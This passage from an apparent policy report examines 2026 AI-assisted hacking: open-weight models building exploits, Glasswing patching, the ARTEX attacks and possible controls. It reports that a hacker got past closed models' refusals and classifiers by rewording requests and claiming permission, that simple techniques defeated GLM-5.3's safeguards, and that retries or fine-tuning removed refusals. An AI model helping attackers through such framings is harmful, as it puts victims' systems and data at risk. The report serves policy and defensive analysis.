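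Hardware is a bigger obstacle. The German site KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, nearly seven times what a 32-gigabyte gaming card holds, though a rented server can supply that much.

### What defenders fixed during the head start

Glasswing's first members had 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. This is a reasonable measure of the head start for building complete exploits, since GLM-5.3 is the first open-weight model reported to build them about as well as Mythos Preview. The value of that time depends on how many flaws defenders repaired, which varies enormously.

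Firefox is the best case. Mozilla reports in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity, meaning that ordinary activity such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Firefox has layers of protection, so an attacker would usually need to combine several such bugs to take over a computer.

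Mozilla's breakdown of the other bugs implies that Mythos Preview found nearly three-quarters of the April total. Mozilla might have found some of these without it. Its software for letting a model write and run its own tests was already turning up serious bugs with Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, and fixes had risen to between 60 and 70 a month in February and March. Anthropic points out that Mythos Preview found over ten times as many bugs as Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier version, but Mozilla was also searching on a larger scale and with better tools by then. The restricted model probably explains much of the April total, though less than the tenfold figure suggests.

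More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort. Few open-source projects have nearly that many contributors, and their results are much weaker. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update, Mythos Preview had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 suspected serious flaws. Outside experts, and occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as claimed. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

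It was early to judge in May, since most of the 90-day periods had only just begun. But Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic had to report a flaw by 30 May for the maintainer to have the full 90 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Most of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software will have missed that date.

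An outside review found only modest progress after nearly five months. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger. Of 26,153 findings, about 2,500 had reached maintainers. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, so maintainers had fixed between 8 and 17 per cent of what they had received. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of findings as high or critical, but maintainers agreed on only 51.3 per cent, so the backlog is less alarming than its size suggests.

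It's harder to say what the companies in Glasswing achieved. Anthropic reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, but this counts discoveries, not repairs. Many repairs seem to have followed. One Palo Alto Networks release, for instance, contained over five times as many patches as usual. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust it. Anthropic has a sound reason to withhold them, because publishing unrepaired flaws would help attackers, but withholding them leaves the largest claimed benefit unverified.

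A comparison in Anthropic's own update weakens the case for restricting access to the most capable models. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Anthropic doesn't say how serious the flaws were. It attributes the speed to the businesses owning the code they repaired, whereas volunteers maintain much open-source software. So the number of repairs may depend more on who has the staff and authority to make them than on which model finds the flaws.

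### The dispute over restriction

Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thinks the attempt to keep these skills from attackers has already failed. His central example in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) is a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker carelessly edited a résumé on the server used for the attacks and often gave the models only vague instructions. By June those models were no longer at the frontier, and Uren argues that a locally hosted model such as Qwen 3.6 could now do the same job. He concludes that governments should stop trying to restrict models and focus on securing computer systems.

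Uren doesn't report a test of the claim about Qwen. The small Qwen models that García-Carrasco and colleagues tested often failed to turn a known flaw into a working input. The claim is still plausible, because routine break-ins may require much less than that.

In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker got past these by rewording the requests and claiming to have permission for the work. Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent. This is a strong argument against relying on refusals and classifiers and a decent one for vetting, because a vetted-user programme can ask for proof of identity before it accepts a claim of permission.

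Uren's case is weakest on the hardest skill, writing complete exploits. In the July government tests, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 of the 41 targets, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Restricting access was therefore still keeping some of this capability from attackers in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.3 has since narrowed the gap with the closed models but not closed it.

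Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, makes a different argument, that restriction hurts defenders more than attackers. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) reasons that defenders are more numerous, have far more computing power and can check software before they release it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation, so AI helps them less. They are also unlikely to depend on a closed model monitored by its developer when they could remove an open model's safety training and train it further for attacks. Saxe would make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse.

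A recent breach at the model repository Hugging Face, involving OpenAI's models, supports part of this. Axios reports that safeguards on American models, meant to slow attackers, got in the way of Hugging Face's investigation, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

But the hacker in Uren's article is a difficult case for Saxe's argument. The hacker relied on closed models for more than 1,000 sessions, and the models' monitors hardly reacted. The hacker also seems to have been fairly unskilled, and unskilled attackers stand to gain much more from AI than the expert teams Saxe has in mind. Saxe observed on 1 July that AI had not yet caused a security crisis, but the attacks since the summer make that less reassuring.

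Restricting access could give defenders a useful head start even if the restriction doesn't last. Anthropic expected many companies to build models like Mythos Preview soon, and argued in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release one safely. If that was true, a general release in April would have given attackers the model at the same time as Mozilla, while those bugs were still in Firefox. Saxe can reply that a general release would also have given the model to thousands of defenders who weren't on Anthropic's list.

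On the evidence so far, giving defenders a few months' head start with models that can build complete exploits seems worthwhile if the defenders who get it can make repairs quickly, as Mozilla could. Open-source volunteers were short of people to check and repair flaws, and wider access to Mythos Preview might have brought them more reports than they could handle. Saxe's position is stronger for skills that open-weight models already have, because restricting access to those skills hinders defenders somewhat while doing almost nothing to stop attackers.

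### Small models and open teachers

Someone training a small model to hack needs a teacher model, among other things. Access restrictions affect only the teacher, and only if the best one is closed.

Restricting access to the most capable models makes almost no difference for routine skills. PrivEsc-LLM's open-weight teacher came within one percentage point of Claude Opus 4.7 on the Vienna benchmark, so the Vienna team lost almost nothing by not using a closed teacher.

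Restriction matters more for building exploits, because a student model can imitate only attempts that succeed. Judging by Z.ai's six-hour exploit test, a trainer who must use GLM-5.3 instead of Anthropic's model loses nearly half of the successful attempts a teacher could supply, probably the hardest ones. Products that return only a patch are especially useful here because they don't reveal the trajectory a student would need to copy.

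Nobody can withhold the method in the same way. ChinaTechNews reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 with the open-source tools slime and SAO. Building practice environments is largely programming, which open-weight models do nearly as well as closed ones. In Z.ai's tests, for example, GLM-5.3 came within three points of Fable 5 on the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE.

Restricting access can delay a small specialist model from learning a skill, but only until an open-weight model is good enough at that skill to teach it. For hacking in general, that takes roughly four to seven months. Open-weight models can already teach privilege escalation, so the rules for using Mythos 5 don't affect who can train the next PrivEsc-LLM.

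## From a trained skill to a real attack

A specialist like PrivEsc-LLM covers only one step of an intrusion. To do damage with it, an attacker also has to choose a target, gain entry, avoid detection, link the steps and profit from the result. Generated environments teach some of these skills much better than others.

The author of a practice task has chosen the target and usually made sure that it has a flaw. A real attacker doesn't know which of a thousand organisations is vulnerable, or how. The hardest tests are starting to include this problem. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models recently solved AISI's most difficult practice network, in which nobody had planted a flaw.

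The biggest omission is detection. Most practice environments have no active defenders, so training gives a model no reason to avoid being noticed. On a real network, a clumsy attempt may alert someone who then closes the way in. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests now need active defenders because models have outgrown passive targets. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

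Practice environments also leave out the step of making money from an attack. An exercise ends when the model finds the flag, while a criminal still has to work out which files are valuable and then sell them or extort their owner. Selling and extortion involve dealing with other people, which a verifier can't easily score.

Even so, an unreliable model may be worth using. On average, an attempt pays if:

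p × v > c

Here p is the chance of success, v is what a success is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of an attempt, including the risk of getting caught. If an attempt costs $10 and a success brings in $5,000, the attacker breaks even with one success in 500 attempts. Cheap automation can therefore make up for a low success rate when the attacker doesn't care who the victim is. It helps much less against one particular, well-defended organisation.

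### Turning Firefox fixes into attacks

Finding a flaw can be the slowest part of an attack, but defenders sometimes reveal flaws by publishing fixes. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before the new version reaches users. It describes them there as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), but anyone who recognises a security fix can work out what it repairs. The time between publication and delivery is called the patch gap.

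In October, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap with the resources of an unsophisticated hacker. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises the experiment. For each Firefox version, the team gave the model the browser, a few simple tools and whatever information was public on the day of release. They initially instructed it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. The model then worked without help for up to 48 hours, choosing which flaws to use and how to combine them.

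GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time it built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

The $1,000 per success excludes most of the experiment's cost. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, so the six successes made up at most about 6 per cent of the total. A new attacker would also have to pay some of these set-up costs, but only once.

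The six successes are also not independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all needed the same second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's protections. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release, so future attacks of this kind should be harder. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed, although the team also spent around $100,000 on them. Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might still succeed.

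Closed models could already do this work. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. This rate isn't directly comparable with GLM-5.3's six out of six, because GLM-5.3 could pick whichever fix seemed most promising in each release. Mythos Preview also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. Epoch AI did not test whether open-weight models can do the same without source code.

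No provider's safeguards stopped the Firefox experiment, which the team had presented to the model as a security exercise. This fits simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

The study complicates the case for giving defenders a head start. Programmes like Glasswing help them find and fix more flaws, but each published fix also helps attackers locate the flaw. Restricting access to the model that found it doesn't stop them from using an open-weight model to turn the fix into an exploit. GLM-5.3 needed two days at most to do this, and Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so an exploit could work for several days. The value of a head start therefore depends on how quickly fixes reach users as well as how quickly defenders write them.

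### Novices and agents

RAND, a research institute, first studied this question with people. It gave novices and more technical users, some with a security background, up to eight hours to solve a set of capture-the-flag challenges with the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to their results, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. They used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung. The agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, and all of them together cost under $20. The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do work that fairly technical people failed at a year earlier.

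This is plausible, but the second study had no novices. The researchers typed the prompts themselves, and a beginner might not notice that an agent had stalled or know what to attack outside an exercise. The second study also used newer models and ran them as agents instead of having them advise a person through a chat window, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the harness.

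Both models were closed, but the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, so someone with a rented server could probably get similar results today. RAND did not test a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Many of the autumn's attackers used ARTEX, an open-source harness that divides an intrusion among several AI agents. It has no model of its own and works with almost any model. Its developer released it in July for authorised security tests. An FBI alert of 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), reports that attackers have used ARTEX since at least August and that some gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. The tool generates plenty of detectable activity, but at that speed defenders have little time to act on an alarm.

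According to the same alert, attackers using ARTEX stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They also used it in an attack on customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company, which led to attempted sign-ins to accounts at more than 2,250 organisations further down the supply chain.

The developer took ARTEX off the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading, so the harness turned out to be about as hard to recall as a model's weights. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet between June and late November, 90 per cent of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the consoles belong to researchers and security testers.

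On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the lower cost of attacks to harnesses like ARTEX "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks the agency saw. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers access they could use later (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

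Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate was at least seven times higher. AI is a suspected factor in many of these cases. But a single breach at a shared supplier can produce many reports, so the number of separate attacks may have risen less.

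The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a 5 December notice, widens the warning from ARTEX to AI-driven attacks in general. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) It describes campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure worldwide. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not identify the victims or the culprits. But the US cybersecurity agency CISA had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

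The best-known attack on a government came before all of this, in July. Over four days, AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records, according to Dream, the Israeli AI company that discovered the attack. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a CNN report, cites experts who believe it was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. Taiwan's digital ministry instead describes a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents. It also says the affected bodies "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). The attackers can't have run their own copy of GLM-5.3, because Z.ai did not release the weights until 28 August.

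### Which models the attackers used

| Record | Model | Open weights? | Small? | Specially trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, July | Not named | Unknown; the agent software was open-source | Unknown | Unknown |
| ARTEX attacks since August | Mostly DeepSeek's Flash models | Probably | Probably not | No sign of it |
| UK rise since September | Not named | Some were | Unknown | Unknown |
| Japanese breach reports, October | Not named | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
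| FBI notice of 5 December | Not named | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The best information on which models attackers use comes from ARTEX systems under their control. According to the FBI's November alert, Chinese models were the most common on these systems, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The Flash models are capable and fairly cheap, and they don't obviously refuse work that the user describes as a penetration test. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the open-weight teacher in the Vienna experiment, belongs to this family and is too large to run on a gaming graphics card.

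Attackers don't necessarily run these models themselves. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal the keys that give customers access to hosted AI models. The groups then used the stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. The company hosting a model can sometimes detect and cancel a stolen key, even if the model's weights are public.

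None of these investigations traced an attack to a small model trained in generated environments, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has used one. Investigators mostly see network traffic, commands and leftover files, and a harness may leave much the same traces whichever model it uses. A hosted model leaves records with its provider, but a model on the attacker's own computer doesn't. Even if the police seized that computer, the model's parameters would reveal little about how it was trained.

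The FBI's evidence about DeepSeek also probably comes from less careful attackers, since it depends on systems that investigators could examine. Several models may also leave traces on the same victim. In RAND's tests, one model built on progress that another had already made on the target. Sperisen and colleagues expect this to make attribution harder.

The record suggests that small specialist models are not yet common among ordinary criminals. If they were, some would probably have turned up alongside the DeepSeek models. A simple explanation is that a large general model costs little, or nothing with a stolen key, and can attempt every step of an intrusion, while a specialist takes work to train and covers only one. Criminals could turn to specialists if hosting companies got better at cutting attackers off, because a small model can run on a home computer, where no hosting company can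 shut it down.

Some of these attacks may already have used a large model trained partly in generated environments. ARTEX supports GLM, among other models, and Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 partly in such environments, though the FBI does not single out GLM-5.3.

### An acceleration or a step change

In early October, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that little had changed since GLM-5.3's weights came out. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes his forecast that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He expected a clear increase in attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a step change in risk.

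Others had expected far worse. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if the model fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Lambert replied that people who feared open-weight models had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that these models would cripple digital infrastructure, and that the prediction was about to be proved wrong.

"Black October" then brought a rush of announcements of critical flaws in widely used software. On 30 October Lambert still largely stood by the forecast, but felt nervous about it and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what would be an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. Lambert also gave more credit to those who had warned of a new era of instability without predicting collapse.

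An attacker with Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still have to set up a website and get Firefox users to visit it. As Lambert points out, this shows why a flaw doesn't lead straight to harm. But these steps are among the more routine ones, and criminals managed them long before AI.

So far the evidence mostly fits an acceleration of existing kinds of attack. The NCSC saw old weaknesses exploited faster, and in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) it judges that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals. A series of outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several banks in mid-November, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking them to the ARTEX tool.

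The timing also suggests that GLM-5.3 was not the main cause of the autumn's attacks. ARTEX appeared weeks before the model's weights, and attackers mostly ran it with DeepSeek's models. A cheap harness may have mattered more than an increase in the models' skill. If so, the attacks are a poor test of Lambert's forecast, which was about models that can build complete exploits.

Fasano and colleagues are more worried than Lambert. They judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious actors, though they accept that the model can also help defenders. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years. On 1 December the agency responded to AISI's latest result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

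That title doesn't contradict Lambert, whose forecast was about harm rather than capability. Harm can lag behind capability for some time while attackers learn to use a new tool. By 5 December GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only 99 days, and victims may take longer than that to discover a careful intrusion.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that criminals may do billions of dollars of damage with open models, but says there is no need to act before the harm appears. Waiting for evidence would be foolish with a superintelligent AI planning a takeover, because it would hide its preparations until it was ready. Criminal hacking does visible damage along the way, so people can respond to it. But with open weights, a late response can restrict only the next model, not the one that caused the damage.

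Neither side in this argument has defined how large an increase would count as a step change, and either could cite Japan's sevenfold rise as support. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) sets a better example by ending with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack may happen, whether it is cyber, biological or chemical. The paper, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, also examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute.

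The autumn's attacks don't settle these predictions, because none of the reports describes them as terrorism. A year without a major terrorist attack would also do little to show that Lambert was right, since such attacks are rare anyway. If one does happen, investigators will need to find out which model the attackers used and how they obtained it to judge whether a developer's or distributor's mistake contributed. That information is not public for most of the attacks since July.

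## Controls that do not rely on training compute

To make and use a small hacking model, someone needs a base model, practice tasks, usually a teacher model, some chips and a target with a weakness. Governments and companies can intervene at each of these points without counting training compute. Most of these measures would slow or expose some attackers, but few would affect a person who already has a base model and a gaming graphics card.

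### Testing a model after specialist training

Before OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this "malicious fine-tuning". The simulated attacker had technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time, and could do a lot of extra post-training but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

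Researchers used gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. Extra reinforcement learning brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without much loss of general ability. The researchers then trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept professional-level challenges for the final test.

The training added very little hacking skill to gpt-oss-120b. Its score on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and ended three points below OpenAI's closed model o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model never completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried fine-tuning it on a stronger model's successes and letting it choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four points. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model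 stayed below the "High" level in the company's framework.

Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

No compute threshold seems to have required any of this. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would be about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at full speed, so the model was probably below even the European threshold.

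The result seems to conflict with the Vienna experiment, where $121 of training more than doubled the success rate of a small model, Qwen3 4B. One reason for the difference is that gpt-oss-120b had already been trained extensively as an agent. Most of its failures were general, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving up on a promising approach, and more hacking practice did little to fix them. Qwen3 4B had more room to improve, and its test mostly matched its practice tasks. OpenAI's training set was also limited in size and variety, which Wallace and colleagues list among the study's weaknesses, and it contained no previously unknown flaws in real software.

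Z.ai's later work suggests that the choice of practice tasks matters a lot. Post-training alone took its model from 39 working exploits (GLM-5.2) to 130 (GLM-5.3). If GLM-5.3 stayed below 10^25 FLOP, that post-training cost at most about $5 million in chip time, which is also a seven-figure budget. This estimate assumes that the chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed and rented at the price the Vienna team used. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 might therefore have revealed the danger two months early if the testers had environments as good as Z.ai's, but it might well have missed the danger if they had used 264 old competition challenges.

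Later open models also weaken one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing gpt-oss, that it would add little to what people could already download. By that standard, a developer could now release any model no more capable than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Wallace and colleagues had already warned that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels without any single release standing out, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

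OpenAI concentrated on the larger model, which makes sense if it is stronger at everything. But the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, so it is the one people can use at home.

### A trigger based on a fixed training budget

A regulator could turn OpenAI's exercise into a capability threshold by fixing the training budget. Suppose testers may spend $10,000 on chip time for each skill, about five times the likely cost of all the training in the Vienna project. If s(0) is the share of held-out tasks that the model completes as released, and s(B) is the share it completes after training with budget B, then:

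gain = s(B) − s(0)

Qwen3 4B's score in the Vienna test rose from 40.8 to 93.3 per cent, a gain of 52.5 points. Gemma 4 31B scored 80.8 per cent without special training, so it could gain at most 19.2 points. A trigger based only on the gain would flag Qwen3 4B but pass a model that had the whole skill from the start. The final level, s(B), is a better measure of danger. The gain is still worth reporting because it shows how far a test of the released model would have understated the risk.

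The threshold also has to measure a skill that is dangerous enough to matter. Many small models could probably learn textbook privilege escalation for $10,000, so a threshold on that skill would cover a large share of them. Building working exploits would be a better skill to measure. Given six hours per task, GLM-5.2 built them for 4.5 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks and GLM-5.3 for 15 per cent. A threshold of 10 per cent would cover GLM-5.3 as released, but it would cover GLM-5.2 only if $10,000 of training could more than double its score, which nobody seems to have tested.

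Small tests would produce many false alarms and misses. With 120 attempts before training and 120 after, a model that starts with a success rate of around 45 per cent has to improve by about 13 percentage points before testers can be reasonably sure that the gain isn't chance. Testers would also have to keep whole families of weaknesses out of training, as the Vienna team did with one family.

The chip time for testing ten skills would cost $100,000, about 2 per cent of the $4.8 million that training gpt-oss-120b would have cost at the same rental price. The burden would be much larger for the developer of a small model. Training Qwen3 4B would have cost between $130,000 and $1.4 million, so the tests would add between 7 and 78 per cent. Paying people to build good environments would probably cost more than the chips. Government testers such as AISI and CAISI could reduce this burden by keeping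 a secret set of environments and running the tests themselves.

A fixed budget will also produce more skill each year as training methods improve. A model that passes in 2026 might fail the same test in 2027, when nobody can withdraw the model. The threshold should therefore be well below the level of skill that would worry the regulator.

It's unclear who could make developers take such a test. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has not settled how to balance openness and control. In one speech in July, President Xi called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". In the United States, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce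 foreseeable risks as well. Vagle (2026) considers it uncertain in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. A requirement to test models might be easier to defend in court than a requirement to get a licence before publishing them.

Even a worldwide rule would affect only future models, not Qwen3 4B or the teacher that helped to train PrivEsc-LLM.

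### Safeguards in the weights

A developer can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, or train it so that its safeguards survive later changes. Downloaded copies still have these safeguards, at least at first.

The gpt-oss project offers one test of leaving biology text out of training data. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without this cut. After training both models to stop refusing, Wallace and colleagues found that the two did about equally well on biology, so the cut seems to have made little difference. More thorough filtering may work better. In the title of a 2025 paper that Wallace and colleagues cite, O'Brien and colleagues state that filtering "builds tamper-resistant safeguards" into open-weight models.

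Filtering training data is less suited to hacking than to biology. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks depend more on general reasoning and programming than on memorised exploits, and that an agent can look up what it doesn't know. Removing everything useful to a hacker from the training data would also make the model a poor programmer. Missing knowledge seemed to hold PrivEsc-LLM back when attacking containers, but in the worm experiment a harness gave the model information about flaws newer than its training data.

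Training a model to refuse is much more common. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure how much danger the refusals conceal:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects that the model answers correctly, and compliance is the share of harmful requests it agrees to help with. The model's score is accuracy multiplied by compliance, and the safety gap is how much that score rises when someone removes the model's refusals. For example, a model with 60 per cent accuracy and 5 per cent compliance scores 3 per cent. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 95 per cent and accuracy stays the same, the score rises to 57 per cent and the gap is 54 points.

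Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap widens with size. Larger models know more, so removing their refusals exposes more. These results do not show that small models are safe. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing but always answers would score about 25 per cent. More importantly, the toolkit measures what a model already knows, while the Vienna team added a skill that its model mostly lacked.

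The safeguards have not proved durable. Dombrowski and colleagues cite research in which small changes to the fine-tuning procedure defeated safeguards designed to resist tampering. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also accidentally weaken refusals. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. Refusals therefore barely slow an attacker, though they can still hinder a security professional who doesn't know how to remove them.

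A model that resisted specialist training would be an advance. Wallace and colleagues expect future open releases to need something like this, because small open models may eventually reach the "High" level too. Hacking is a difficult place to start because it overlaps so much with ordinary system administration, so a model that can't learn privilege escalation may also be bad at looking after a Linux server.

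### Withholding the training materials

Normann and colleagues published their generators, trajectories and finished model. If they had withheld all three, others could still have replaced the model and trajectories for little money, but the ten generators would take perhaps a few weeks of work by someone who understands the weaknesses and can write reliable verifiers.

The generators are therefore the most valuable thing to withhold, though withholding them achieves nothing if the finished model is public. They are also what other researchers most need in order to check the result or test a defence.

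Some developers already withhold models or training details. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in outline and did not release the trained models, and Cisco kept its largest Antares model for internal use.

The best argument for building offensive models comes from Zhuo and colleagues, whose first author also led the CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero projects. They argue that a shortage of skilled people has protected most organisations for more than a decade. An elaborate attack took months, so it was worthwhile only against a valuable target, and others faced generic automated attacks. AI agents can tailor attacks to thousands of neglected systems and still make a profit if most attempts fail. Defenders need to know which flaws attackers can actually use, and they can't learn this from a tool that only lists flaws.

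Zhuo and colleagues therefore want tests that cover the whole course of an attack and agents trained to find flaws in real software. They would confine these agents to audited practice networks and use what the agents learn to train others that only defend. They argue for training offensive agents but not for giving them to everyone, so their proposal is compatible with a norm against publishing them.

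That norm might disadvantage independent researchers and small firms, since they are unlikely to have an audited network. AISI lists private hosting among the benefits of open weights, and this benefit matters a lot to penetration testers who have promised not to send a client's data to an outside company.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish evaluation methods and results, but share generators, successful trajectories and trained specialist models only with people who identify themselves. Restricting access this way would do little to limit privilege escalation, which standard courses teach. It could do more to limit exploit building, because successful attempts are still scarce.

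### Checks on vendors and teachers

Some developers buy their training materials, so sellers can ask who they are. Dagher (2026) writes in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American companies sell AI training data to Chinese laboratories, and that the US government could use existing law to stop these sales. A vendor that sells hacking environments under large contracts could check its customers with little burden on legitimate ones.

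Such checks might slow a large laboratory a little, although Z.ai already has AI agents that build environments. They would hardly affect an individual, who can download the roughly 1,000 security tasks that Xiaomi released or ask an open-weight model to write more.

The company that hosts a teacher model could also look for customers who are collecting successful attacks, but they would be easy to overlook. The Vienna team's successful trajectories came to about 19 million tokens, while AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt at its simulated company network. AISI estimates that one such run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Even with the failed attempts and the rereading included, the Vienna team's use of its teacher could look like that of one busy security tester.

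The host could probably see that the customer was practising attacks, but not whether the customer planned to train a model on the results. If the host refused service, the customer could rent a server and run an open-weight teacher there. Checks make more sense for closed teachers, which are better at building exploits and can't be copied to another server.

### Whether a cloud company could notice a $121 job

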